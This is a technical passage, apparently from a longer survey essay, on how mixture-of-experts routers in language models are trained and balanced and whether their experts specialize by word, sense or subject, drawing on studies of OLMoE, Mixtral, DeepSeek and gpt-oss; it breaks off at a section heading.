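The product δ·Eᵢ estimates how much the loss would change if the layer's output contained a little more of expert i. For expert 3 it is 1 × 4 − 2 × 0 = 4, and for expert 1 it is 1 × (−4) − 2 × 8 = −20. For the blended output (2, 2) it is −2. The gradient on expert 3's score is therefore 0.75 × (4 + 2) = 4.5, and on expert 1's score it is 0.25 × (−20 + 2) = −4.5. Training lowers expert 3's score and raises expert 1's by changing their rows of the router matrix in proportion to x, so tokens with similar hidden states will also shift toward expert 1.

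This is the gate's rule from 1991, except that it uses each expert's estimated effect on the loss instead of its squared error. DeepSeek-V3's sigmoid scores add another positive factor to the formula but don't change the comparison, which is always about which output would have made the next token more probable.

This formula gives zero when the router selects only one expert, because a single normalized weight is always 1. Shazeer and colleagues thought a router would need at least two experts to compare. *Switch Transformers* (2021) showed that one is enough if the layer computes the weights over all the experts before dropping the unselected ones. The selected expert's weight is then below 1, and training can raise or lower it.

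In either design, the router gets no information about what the unselected experts would have output. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) tested four models by replacing the router's selection with other sets of experts of the same size and checking how probable each set made the correct next token. On tokens that the model predicted confidently, the router's choices compared well with the alternatives. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, better sets consistently existed, and the router's preferences carried no information about which experts would do better. In two of the models, retraining only the last router changed results on competition mathematics. An arbitrator among goals needs some measure of what each side stands to lose, as in W-learning, and these routers have none.

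### What the experts compete for

The experts compete for tokens because each learns only from the tokens it receives. Shazeer and colleagues observed that the router tended to settle on the same few experts, because the favored ones trained faster and so were chosen even more often.

Training doesn't make the experts compete over outcomes. It computes one error signal, δ, per token at each layer and scales it by the routing weights. An expert has no reward to lose when a token goes to another expert, and if the model refuses a request, training doesn't record a win for one expert and a loss for another.

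A shared loss could still produce drives. Each expert is trained to minimize that loss over its own tokens, so if the router sent one expert mostly the openings of refusals, that expert could acquire a lasting push toward refusing. The undivided agent that managed four bodily needs shows that a single training signal can produce several goals. But experts could become drives in this way only if the router sorted tokens by something relevant to goals, which training doesn't directly reward.

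DeepSeek's latest training recipe uses "expert" in a second sense, which could cause confusion. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company first trains separate models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own rewards, and calls these models experts too. It then trains one final model to imitate them, using a loss on the final model's output. That loss reaches the final model's routed experts as the same scaled δ.

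### Keeping the load even

Without correction, the competition for tokens tends to leave a few experts processing nearly all of them, which wastes the other experts' parameters. It also wastes hardware, because large models keep their experts on different chips and the whole layer has to wait for the busiest chip.

*Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2021) measured how much performance suffers without load balancing. It used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses among when it predicts a token, so lower is better. A dense model scored 24.90 on Reddit discussions. Adding 64 experts lowered this only to 24.80 without load balancing, but to 23.65 with it.

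Shazeer and colleagues balanced their layer with two extra losses, one for the total routing weight each expert received and another for the number of examples. *Switch Transformers* combined them into a single term for a layer of n experts:

balancing loss = α n Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router assigned to it. The coefficient α, set at 0.01, keeps this term small relative to the main loss. With four experts in equal use, every f and P is ¼, so n Σ fᵢPᵢ = 4 × 4 × 1/16 = 1. If one expert receives every token with probability 1, the result is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. If two experts each receive half the tokens with an average probability of ½, it is 4 × (¼ + ¼) = 2.

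Training can't adjust fᵢ directly, because it is based on a count that jumps when a token switches experts and has no useful gradient. Training adjusts Pᵢ instead, and the gradient on Pᵢ is αnfᵢ. An expert with 70 percent of the tokens therefore gets seven times as much downward pressure as one with 10 percent. The pressure depends on an expert's share of the tokens, not on their content.

*Switch Transformers* also capped how many tokens an expert could process at once. Tokens over the cap, usually less than 1 percent, were dropped, meaning they skipped the experts and went straight to the next layer. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes load balancing good enough that no tokens were dropped during training.

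A balancing loss can pull the router away from the selection that best predicts the next token. DeepSeek's alternative, described by Wang, Gao and colleagues in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), uses the correction described earlier, a small bias in each expert's score that affects only selection. After every batch of training text, the method lowers each overloaded expert's bias by a fixed step and raises each underused expert's bias by the same amount. They settled on a step of 0.001.

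Suppose one place is left for a token, and the two closest experts score 0.62 and 0.60. If the first has been busy for 20 batches and the second idle, their biases could be −0.02 and +0.02. The adjusted scores are then 0.60 and 0.62, so the layer picks the second expert. The first loses the place only because of recent traffic.

In a model with 3 billion parameters, the bias method reduced perplexity slightly, from 7.97 to 7.92. It improved balance much more, cutting the busiest expert's excess over an even share of tokens from 52 percent to 4 percent. The biases remain in the finished model, so some of the apparent preference in a routing log is left over from balancing the load across experts.

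### Balancing over one text or many

Requiring an even load within every text is much stricter than requiring one across the whole training set. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Demons in the Detail* that most training software had been imposing something close to the stricter requirement without anyone intending it. The software calculated the balancing loss on each small group of texts that a chip processed at once. If a group contained only computer code, the router had to spread that code over all the experts.

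The researchers trained a model with 3.4 billion parameters, balancing over 4 texts at a time in one version and 512 in another. The larger group lowered average perplexity from 8.17 to 8.04, and experts with a clear preference for certain subjects appeared. To check whether the variety of the texts or the number of tokens was responsible, the researchers also balanced over small random samples of tokens from the large batch. Perplexity was again 8.04, so variety was responsible. The bias method depended even more on group size, with a perplexity of 8.52 for small groups and 8.08 for large ones.

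Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) add in *RouterInterp* that balancing over small groups should push unlike things onto the same expert. If every subject has to be spread across all the experts, each expert gets a piece of every subject, which would make it unlikely to function as a drive.

### Why a router might ignore what a text has in common

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, who showed that similar hidden states get similar router scores, also proved a result about load balancing. Suppose every hidden state in a batch is the sum of a shared part μ and an individual part ξᵢ, and that the individual parts average out to zero:

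xᵢ = μ + ξᵢ

The router matrix W maps the shared part, μ, to score changes, Wμ, that are the same for every token. If these changes raise some experts' scores more than others, they push all tokens toward those experts and make the load uneven. According to the proposition, if a router nearly minimizes the balancing loss, Wμ must change every expert's score by the same amount. An equal change to all scores alters neither the ranking nor the routing weights, so the shared part doesn't affect which experts are selected.

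The proof covers scores close to zero, where the exponential formula for the weights is nearly linear. Suppose there are four experts and μ changes their scores by 0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. The individual parts cancel in the average, which leaves average routing probabilities of about 0.35, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.15. The simplified balancing loss in the proof is the sum of squared distances from an even 0.25, which here is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If μ instead adds 0.4 to every score, the average probabilities are all 0.25 and the loss is zero.

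They found signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model trained with a balancing loss. The hidden states of different tokens became more similar deeper in the network, but after layer 11 the router's outputs showed no matching increase in similarity. The router had learned to respond only weakly to the direction the tokens had most in common.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick don't draw the following inference. A goal that stays the same throughout a text, such as helping one user debug a program, may be represented in every token's hidden state. If so, it would be part of μ, and a router that had to balance the load within each text would learn to disregard it. The goal would then have little influence on which experts the router selected, though it could still shape the model's behavior, because the selected experts receive the whole hidden state, including μ, and attention also carries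 information between tokens. This is nearly the opposite of arbitrating among goals, since the router would respond to whatever changed from one token to the next.

This inference rests on some shaky assumptions. The simplified loss uses average probabilities and leaves out the count of selected tokens. In real training, the main loss also affects the router, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect the router's response to shared directions to weaken but not disappear. They didn't test whether the shared direction contains anything about goals, and it could consist mostly of features common to all English text.

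Batch size matters even more. Suppose half the texts in a batch involve goal A and use experts 1 and 2, and the other half involve goal B and use experts 3 and 4. Over the whole batch, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens, and n Σ fᵢPᵢ has its balanced value of 1. Within any single text the value is 2, so only balancing text by text would discourage this arrangement. A goal present in every text, such as a general tendency to be helpful, would count as shared either way.

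The evidence is also weaker for models balanced without the loss. Two of them, Trinity Mini and Moonlight, showed no suppression of the shared direction. One likely reason is that if μ favors certain experts, their biases can fall until the load is even, so the router doesn't have to change. But both models also used a different training algorithm, Muon, so the missing loss may not be the whole explanation. In Trinity, the hidden states also didn't grow more alike with depth, which left less to suppress. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4 are intermediate cases, since they rely on biases but add a small loss that discourages extreme imbalance within a single text.

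### How much does the choice of expert matter?

Roller and colleagues tested a router that couldn't arbitrate anything, the kind of fixed routing that DeepSeek-V4 uses in its early layers. Before training, they built a table that assigned each token in the vocabulary to one expert, filling the emptiest experts first. They compared this with the learned router from *Switch Transformers*:

| Test | Learned router | Fixed table |
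|---|---|---|
| Reddit, one layer of 64 experts | 23.65 | 23.16 |
| Reddit, one layer of 128 experts | 23.52 | 22.89 |
| Reddit, five layers of 16 experts | 23.00 | 23.21 |
| Mixed English text, one layer of 64 experts | 27.41 | 26.99 |
| Wikipedia, vocabulary of 8,008 tokens | 11.67 | 11.58 |
| Wikipedia, vocabulary of 267,739 tokens | 31.76 | 32.32 |

The numbers are perplexities, and only those in the same row are comparable. The fixed table had the lower perplexity in four of the six comparisons. Purely random assignment did almost as well, at 23.22 on the first test. Assigning similar tokens to the same expert did worse, at 23.90, perhaps because similar tokens are the ones that most need different treatment. Assigning experts by position in the text gave 25.07, no better than having no experts. So the assignment had to carry some information about the text, but the current token alone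 gave most of the benefit.

Roller and colleagues took this as a sign that the learned routers of the time weren't very good, and learned routing has mostly done better in later results. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports 62 experiments with small models of 76 to 84 million parameters. Five versions of a learned router reached perplexities of around 34, all within one point of each other. Fixed tables, fixed random assignment and using only one expert per token were worse by 1.1 to 2.2 points, although each of those results comes from a single training run.

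*Self-Routing* (2026) removed the separate router and took the scores directly from the hidden state. In models based on GPT-2, this did about as well as a learned router, while random routing did substantially worse. The hidden state evidently contains information useful for choosing experts, and no separate component has to learn to extract it. The layers that produce the hidden state can presumably learn to put that information where the scores are read.

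A fixed table couldn't settle a conflict between helpfulness and caution, but in these small models it still provided much of the experts' benefit. However, average perplexity is a coarse measure of a router's role in such conflicts. Only a few tokens in a long text may determine whether a model helps or refuses, and a router could have a large effect on those tokens while barely changing the average.

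## Do experts divide the work by word type or by subject?

Early studies of trained mixture models found experts for punctuation, articles and numbers, but almost none for subjects such as biology or philosophy. People often summarized this as experts specializing in syntax rather than topics. That was fair for the models researchers examined between 2022 and early 2024, but it fits later models less well, and some of the early evidence already pointed to specialization by subject.

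### Experts for kinds of words

Zoph, Bello and colleagues (2022), in *ST-MoE*, ran a batch of text through a model with 32 experts per mixture layer and inspected the assignments by hand. The model had been trained to fill in blanks in text. Every mixture layer in its encoder, the part that reads the input, had at least one expert that mostly handled the markers for those blanks. Other experts mostly handled punctuation, articles and conjunctions, verbs, proper names, or numbers. The team picked these examples from among many experts with no clear pattern, so they are not typical.

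The study also used entropy to measure how widely the router spread the blank markers. Entropy is 0 when one expert receives all the markers and about 3.5 when 32 experts share them equally. The encoder's layers scored between 1.2 and 2.2, equivalent to an even split among roughly 3 to 9 experts. Every decoder layer scored 3.4, equivalent to an even split among 30. The same training run had therefore produced clear specialization in the encoder and almost none in the decoder. Zoph and colleagues suspected that the decoder's tokens were too uniform for its experts to specialize, because more of them were blank markers and the model balanced its load over smaller groups of tokens.

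A multilingual version of the model had no experts for particular languages. One expert handled prepositions and similar words, including both "for" and the French "pour". Language experts probably didn't form because of the narrow load balancing described earlier, since each group of tokens came from only two to four texts. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022) described the specialization of experts for articles and similar words as shallow.

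In *Mixtral of Experts*, Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialize by subject. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. The team ran it on the Pile, a large collection of text sorted by source, and counted how often the router selected each expert in the first, middle and last layers. The counts were nearly the same for scientific papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers. The only exception was a set of artificially generated math problems, whose counts differed slightly. Form mattered more than subject. The router always sent the indentation in computer code to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers.

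They also checked how often consecutive tokens went to the same expert. By chance, two tokens would have the same first-choice expert one time in eight. The probability that neither of the second token's two experts matches either of the first token's is 6/8 × 5/7, or 54 percent, so the tokens would share at least one expert 46 percent of the time. The ranges below cover eight kinds of text.

| | Chance | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
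|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same first choice | 12.5% | 14–15% | 24–28% | 20–26% |
| At least one expert shared | 46% | 45–50% | 62–67% | 45–54% |

Neighboring tokens are usually different words, so a router that responded only to the word should stay close to chance, as the first layer does. The middle layer is well above chance, so its router must be responding to something that neighboring tokens share, although these counts don't show whether that is grammar or subject.

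The strongest case for routing by word came from *OpenMoE* (2024), for which Xue, Zheng and colleagues trained their own models with 32 experts per layer. Tokens from books, code and encyclopedia articles spread almost evenly over the experts. Human languages separated somewhat better, with Japanese and Korean tokens often going to the same expert. The clearest pattern was that a token went to the same few experts regardless of context, which the team called context-independent specialization. This held for "ed" in both "preferred" and "led", and for "an" both as an article and as the start of "another". One expert's most common tokens included "can", "will" and "would", and another's included "have", "has" and "had".

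One OpenMoE expert seemed to specialize in code and math. The tokens most often routed to it included the equals sign and the line break, which are common in both. Suppose an expert handles every equals sign and nothing else, and these signs make up 3 percent of the tokens in code but 0.1 percent in novels. That expert would be used 30 times as often on code as on novels, and a researcher who counted only by subject could easily label it a programming expert.

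Routing in OpenMoE also settled very early. The router's assignment of individual tokens to experts barely changed between saved versions of the model, even after the team cut code from 52 to 20 percent of the training data and changed the training objective. The team suggested that once an expert has learned to handle a token, sending the token elsewhere raises the loss, so training pushes the router to send it back. They proposed removing the trainable router after the first stage of training.

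### Subjects begin to show

Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, used a model with 64 experts per layer, eight of them active for each token. They measured subject preference as a simple fraction:

subject preference = tokens from the subject that reach the expert ÷ all tokens from the subject

OLMoE activates eight of its 64 experts for each token, so each expert would receive 12.5 percent of tokens if routing were even. On distinctive kinds of text, many experts received far more or far less than that. One expert in the first layer received nearly every token from arXiv, a site for scientific papers, while tokens from general web text were spread much more evenly. In Mixtral, where an even share is 25 percent, the experts stayed close to that level in every layer and on every kind of text.

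Vocabulary can't easily explain the arXiv result. Words like "the" and "of" fill scientific papers but are just as common in general web text, and attention has already mixed in some context before the first router runs, so routing can depend on more than the word itself. But the fraction only measures how much of a subject's text goes to an expert, so an expert that receives nearly all scientific text could also receive plenty of other text.

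OLMoE's router also sent particular words mostly to particular experts. In a middle layer, it ranked one expert first for 98 percent of the occurrences of "Jesus", 90 percent of "God" and 80 percent of "Quran". By chance, each figure would have been about 1.6 percent. This could count as specialization by word or by subject, since certain words appear mostly in texts on certain subjects.

In later layers, the experts' preferences followed the token the model was about to predict more closely than the token it had just read. For example, after "The capital of France is", a late layer's hidden state for "is" already leans toward "Paris", so the router there may pick experts that suit "Paris" even though it is processing "is". Sorting tokens only by the word just read would miss this pattern.

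Muennighoff and colleagues also used saved versions from throughout training to check how early routing settled. After 1 percent of training, up to about 60 percent of the selections matched those of the finished model, compared with the 12.5 percent expected from random routing. After 40 percent of training, up to about 80 percent matched. So routing takes shape early in OLMoE as well, but a good part of it keeps changing for a long time.

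### One word in two senses

A router that responded only to the word would send "bank" to the same experts in every text, as the fixed formula in DeepSeek-V4's early layers does. In *Semantic Specialization in MoE Appears with Scale*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) tested whether routers behave this way, using 1,000 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair shared a word, used in the same sense in some pairs and in different senses in others. The researchers asked the model to define the word in its context and supplied the opening of the model's reasoning, which ended with that word. They recorded which experts processed the word at that point.

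They compared DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 with further training in reasoning, with two sizes of Mixtral. Since models with more experts share fewer of them by chance, they rescaled the overlap:

score = (observed overlap − chance overlap) ÷ (maximum overlap − chance overlap)

If a layer selects k of N experts, two random selections share k²/N experts on average. This chance overlap is 8²/256 = 0.25 experts for DeepSeek-R1 and 2²/8 = 0.5 for Mixtral. Two uses of a word that share five of DeepSeek-R1's eight experts therefore score (5 − 0.25) ÷ (8 − 0.25) = 0.61. A fixed table that assigned experts by word would score 1 on every pair of uses of the same word.

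In all three models, expert overlap was lower when the word's senses differed, especially in the middle layers. The difference was statistically significant, with p-values below 0.0001, even in Mixtral, which had shown no clear preference for subjects. It was largest in DeepSeek-R1, and the researchers suggest that such specialization appears with scale. But DeepSeek-R1 also has 32 times as many experts per layer as Mixtral and a different training history, so size may not be the reason. The test also can't fully separate a word's sense from the subject of the sentence, because sentences about rivers and sentences about loans differ in much more than the meaning of "bank".

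*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that, in a model with 8,192 experts, 86 percent of the experts that processed "bank" differed between a river context and a financial one. The few experts that both contexts shared mostly handled function words such as "the". This result contrasts sharply with OpenMoE's, though it covers only one word in one model.

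Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick made a similar comparison in gpt-oss-20b, using "apple" in everyday text and in computer code. The two uses activated many of the same experts in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. They found the same pattern for a six-token sentence in everyday and medical contexts. They believe OpenMoE routed by token because it hadn't trained for long enough. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training one model for different lengths of time. OpenMoE's routing also showed little sign of changing during training.

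Olson and colleagues argued that DeepSeek-R1's experts specialize in styles of reasoning. They recorded the model's reasoning in a simulated science laboratory and grouped tokens that activated the same learned feature. The tokens grouped with "hypothesis", including "analyzing" and "scientific", all had the same five leading experts: 11, 15, 81, 89 and 90. But experts 15, 81 and 89 were also among the five leading experts for "floor" and "walls", so these three may just be the layer's busiest experts on this kind of text. They also say that experts control high-level reasoning, but they didn't test this by changing the routing to see whether the reasoning changed.

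### The same experts for every subject

In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, into nine groups, such as mathematics, humanities, and business and law. In each layer of three models, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weight for each group. They compared the lists by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of experts two lists share divided by the number that appear on either. Two lists of eight with seven in common score 7/9, or 0.78.

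The average overlap was about 0.87 in all three models, which means two lists of eight would share about seven and a half entries. The models' lowest scores ranged from 0.53 in Qwen3-30B-A3B to 0.80 in OLMoE. A core of two to five experts, which the researchers call a standing committee, received much of the weight. In one late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5 percent of the weight, compared with about 6 percent under an even split.

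This seems hard to reconcile with load balancing, or with what Muennighoff and colleagues saw in the same OLMoE model, where general text spread fairly evenly over the experts. Much of the difference probably comes from which tokens each team counted. Muennighoff and colleagues counted all the tokens in a text, while Wang, Xu and colleagues by default recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same word, such as "Answer", whatever the subject, and the model then has to produce a letter. If routing in later layers depends on the coming token, questions on law and chemistry should use much the same experts at that point, though they could still use different ones in the middle of the question.

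The team also switched off the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy fell from 39 percent to 12 percent for an early layer, 9 percent for a middle one and 3 percent for a late one. The share of questions with no answer rose from 3 percent to between 36 and 38 percent. These experts matter, but removing any other experts with as much weight might do similar damage. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't systematically compare the committee with other experts of equal weight.

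They describe the committee as a control layer that coordinates logic and grammar, but their evidence is much more modest. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly went to the same committee experts across subjects, while technical terms went to a wider range of experts. Zoph and colleagues found much the same in 2022. These results don't show that the committee governs the other experts, because an expert can handle the word "suppose" without controlling the argument it appears in.

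Heavy use and importance can also come apart. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, measured them separately in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. Their three tasks were labeling emotions in television dialogue, answering MMLU questions and solving school math problems. They call an expert a domain expert for a task if the router selects it often and with confidence, and they combine the two in one score:

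S = (1 − H) × A

Here A is how often the expert is active on the task, and H is an entropy that is lower when the router is more certain. A driver expert is one that the output depends on. The researchers found these by disturbing the routing scores and measuring how much the model's predicted probabilities changed. An expert could be both, but most active experts were neither. The driver experts had most of their effect in the middle layers.

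Changing the experts' scores confirmed that both domain and driver experts mattered. Multiplying the domain experts' scores by 0.8 lowered DeepSeek-MoE's accuracy on emotions from 60.8 to 55.6 percent, and doing the same to the driver experts lowered it to 51.5 percent. In Mixtral, the domain experts had the larger effect, lowering accuracy from 51.4 to 43.1 percent, compared with 44.1 percent for the driver experts. Raising the scores improved accuracy by about 2 percent on average for domain experts and 3 percent for driver experts.

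The tasks differ in format as well as subject, so the experts for a "domain" could specialize in answering with a label rather than in a subject. The results also look like changes in ability rather than in goals. With less weight on these experts, the models labeled emotions less accurately, and nothing suggests that they had begun to pursue a different goal. Under the reweighting test, if routing arbitrated among goals, changing the weights should change the models' goal and leave their skill intact.

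### Similar hidden states get similar experts

All of these patterns, by word, by sense and by subject, can come from the linear scoring described earlier. If two tokens have hidden states x and x′, the router matrix W gives them scores that differ by

Wx − Wx′ = W(x − x′)

When the hidden states are close, the scores are close too. In the toy layer from earlier, moving x from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2) changes the four scores by 0.02, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.06. Experts 3 and 1 still have the two highest scores. Only a token whose scores were almost tied would change experts after such a small move.

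Two tokens can have very different hidden states, perhaps in ways that matter to the answer, and still get the same experts. DeepSeek-V3's router turns the 7,168 numbers in a hidden state into 256 scores, so the hidden state can change in at least 6,912 independent directions without affecting any score.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a more precise version, which concentrates on the directions in which real hidden states vary most. They also checked pairs of tokens in five models. Tokens with similar hidden states always had similar scores, while tokens with different hidden states only sometimes did. When they compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones, texts with similar average hidden states used similar experts. Hidden states were less similar between the two kinds of text, which is enough to make some experts look like math specialists. The router doesn't need a category for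 mathematics, because earlier layers already represent mathematical text differently.

This explains where specialization comes from, but it doesn't make the patterns easy to predict. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick give three puzzling examples.

Researchers compared which experts were activated by 60 models' solutions to 30 competition math problems. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together handled 80 percent of the work. Two solutions to the same problem by different models had an overlap of only about 60 percent, the same as two solutions to different problems by one model. Two lists of 20 experts that share 15, for example, contain 25 different experts, so their overlap is 15/25, or 60 percent. Solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped much more. The way a model writes therefore seems to affect routing about as much as the problem it is solving.

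Another puzzle came from giving the model Ling-mini pairs of related prompts. For example, one pair asked for the same concept in plain and in mathematical language, and another asked for solutions to math problems in different languages. Expert use was nearly identical within each pair while the model read the prompts. Once it began to write, expert use stayed similar in some pairs and diverged sharply in others, and the routing on the prompt did not predict which pairs would diverge.

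In the strangest case, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts in its later layers to process a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. The researchers kept only 12 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, chosen by their use on a single handwritten paragraph. This raised the loss on prompts by less than 10 percent but did much more damage when the text included the model's answers. The researchers suspect that gpt-oss prepares to output the same standard opening whatever the prompt, so its late hidden states become alike. Removing the special formatting around the prompt reduced the effect, and a model without reasoning training didn't show a comparable collapse. A similar effect could have made the standing committee look more universal than it is, though that study used other models.

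### Why the results differ

Depth explains several of the disagreements. Near the input, a hidden state mostly represents the word itself, and routing tends to follow the word. In the middle layers, the hidden state contains much more context. These are the layers where neighboring tokens shared the most experts in Mixtral and where word senses separated most clearly. Near the output, the hidden state increasingly reflects the next token. OpenMoE reports no significant differences between layers, which doesn't fit this explanation.

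The number of experts limits how finely a router can divide its input. Mixtral has only 28 possible pairs of experts in each layer, so each pair has to handle many unrelated inputs. Mixtral still separated word senses to some extent, so having few experts weakens specialization but doesn't prevent it.

Mixtral also probably started from a finished dense model, a method called upcycling. The experts begin as copies of a single feed-forward network, and further training has to make them different. Muennighoff and colleagues think this is why Mixtral's experts showed so little preference for subjects. Xue and colleagues suggest that Mixtral didn't route by token as OpenMoE did because the dense model had already learned to represent meaning before the router was added. If both are right, Mixtral was a poor guide to how experts specialize in models that train with a router from the start, although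 people often cited it as typical.

The answer also depends on whether one counts single tokens or whole texts. Suppose an expert handles 15 percent of the tokens in math texts and 11 percent in novels. If both kinds of text are equally common, seeing this expert on a single token raises the probability of math only from 50 to 58 percent, so it hardly seems to be a math expert. But in a text of 1,000 tokens, it will appear about 150 times if the text is math and 110 times if it is a novel. If the tokens were independent, guessing "math" whenever the count exceeds 130 would be right about 97 percent of the time. Neighboring tokens in real text aren't independent, so one expert would do somewhat worse, but a routing log provides evidence from many experts and layers.

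Someone reading a routing log can therefore infer the subject of a text even when no expert specializes in that subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick note that security researchers already treat expert use as a possible leak of users' questions. Fan, Messmer and Jaggi (2024), in *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices*, found that routing whole sequences during training, instead of each token separately, could produce weak specialization by topic.

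### How much of the old claim survives

"Word type and syntax, not subject" still describes many early layers, and it describes OpenMoE well throughout. Few experts specialize in one broad subject. Lasy and colleagues, who studied gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE, report that routing across the Pile's subsets stayed close to each subset's share of the text. They could predict routing much better from fine-grained features of the hidden state than from counts of which tokens went to which experts, so word type isn't the whole explanation either.

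The claim fails as a general rule for middle and late layers, where a word's context changes which experts process it. Routers can also strongly favor particular experts for distinctive kinds of text, as OLMoE does for scientific papers even in the first layer. In short, routing at each layer depends on the parts of the hidden state that the router responds to, which can represent a word, a sense, a subject or the next token.

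None of these is a goal an expert could pursue. The link between routing and the next token also makes routing logs easy to misread. If a model is about to refuse a request, its late hidden states will make the words of a refusal more likely, and its routers will tend to select the experts that usually go with those words. A log would then show different experts before refusals than before helpful answers, even if earlier layers had already determined whether the model would refuse and no expert favored either outcome.

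## Can one expert be given one job description?

A job description for an expert needs two parts, the tokens it handles and what it does to them. Studies that count selections cover only the first part. Three papers from 2026 also tried to cover the second. One concluded that most experts have one narrow job, another that each expert serves a collection of unrelated features, and the third that the organization lies in smaller units spread over many experts.

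### Neurons that track one concept

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) argue that experts have narrow jobs. They began with neurons, the intermediate values that an expert computes between its two matrix multiplications. Each expert in OLMoE has 1,024 of them. In a dense model, a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to describe.

Their method, sparse probing, measures how few neurons it takes to detect a concept, such as "this token is a verb". The researchers collect tokens that fit the concept and tokens that don't, find the k neurons whose average activity differs most between the two groups, and train a simple classifier on those k neurons alone. If one neuron works almost as well as 64, that neuron tracks the concept by itself. They tested 58 concepts in six dense models and six mixtures. The concepts covered parts of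 speech, computer code, surface features such as capital letters, and LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting formulas.

One neuron was often enough for near-perfect detection in the mixture-of-experts models, while the dense models usually needed several. The advantage was smaller in Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, than in models that run a smaller fraction. OLMoE also did better than OLMo-7B, a dense model that uses about seven times as many parameters per token.

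The comparison is somewhat biased toward the mixtures. For each concept, the team kept the best result from any layer and any expert, and OLMoE has about 1.05 million neurons to search, compared with about 350,000 in OLMo-7B. They also tested each expert only on tokens routed to it, so the tokens were already partly sorted. The results show that a mixture usually has at least one clean neuron for a given concept, which is weaker than showing that most of its neurons are clean.

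### Labels for whole experts

If an expert has clean neurons and receives related tokens, one sentence might describe the whole expert. To write that sentence, Herbst and colleagues found the passages where the expert changed the residual stream most, measured by its routing weight times the length of its output vector. Google's Gemini 3 Flash read 20 such passages for each expert, along with the words the expert's output favored, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. The same model, in a separate role, then used the label to judge 20 other passages, 10 from that expert and 10 from other experts in the layer.

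They labeled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and in three layers each of two other models. These are some of the jobs they found, with layers numbered from 0:

| Expert's location | What it responds to | What its output favors |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | "amine" in "glutamine" | Word pieces that continue rare chemical terms |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Legal and patent documents | "patents", "inventor" |
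| OLMoE, layer 14 | Connecting words in texts about role-playing games | "raid", "spell", "class" |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Symbols inside LaTeX formulas | Closing braces |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 44 | Iranian provinces and counties | Place names |

The expert that closes LaTeX braces is easy to miss in a routing log because it receives many kinds of token. Its specialty is much clearer from the tokens its output favors. Herbst and colleagues divided the vocabulary into 5,000 groups of similar tokens and compared each expert's mix of groups with the layer's average, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). This expert scored 0.065 for the tokens it received and 0.349 for the tokens its output favored.

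Most labels earned an F1 score above 0.8. F1 combines precision P, the share of accepted passages that were correct, with recall R, the share of correct passages that the label picked up:

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

One failed label described verbs of achievement and overcoming. Every passage that fit the label was one of the expert's, but only one in ten of the expert's passages fit it, so its F1 was 2 × 1 × 0.1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.18. The expert also favored ordinary verbs such as "pull" and "call".

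A high score doesn't guarantee a correct description either. One label, "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures", scored 0.88. On closer inspection, the expert seemed to respond to letter patterns such as "iy" and "uru", which are common in those names but also occur in the company name GuruFocus.

### How much does an expert raise the next word?

To check the labels against the model's predictions, Herbst and colleagues used direct logit attribution. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, by multiplying the final hidden state by a vector for that token. Because the residual stream is a running sum, the score is a sum too, and each expert's part can be read off:

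contribution to token w = gᵢ Eᵢ(x) · u

Here u is the vector for token w. The model rescales the hidden state before this step, and the method treats the rescaling as fixed. In the toy layer from earlier, the weighted outputs were (3, 0) for expert 3 and (−1, 2) for expert 1. If the vector for "room" is (0.5, 2), expert 3 adds 1.5 to the score for "room" and expert 1 adds 3.5, although expert 1 has a third of expert 3's routing weight.

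The team picked 30 experts at random from three layers of OLMoE and had Gemini write 20 test cases for each, using only the expert's label. In one case, "We need to address the elephant in the room", the expert should activate on the word "the" and its output should favor "room". In most cases, the expert ranked among the top eight in its layer by contribution to the expected word.

Ranking first is good evidence for an expert's label, but ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert, because OLMoE runs only eight per layer. In the control, the router left the expert out 80 percent of the time on sentences written for other experts. This is also weak evidence, because the router leaves out an average OLMoE expert on 87.5 percent of all tokens.

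Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, although they didn't switch off any experts. The method also measures only an expert's direct effect on the final scores. An expert in layer 4 may affect those scores mainly by changing what the later layers receive.

### An expert as a collection of unrelated features

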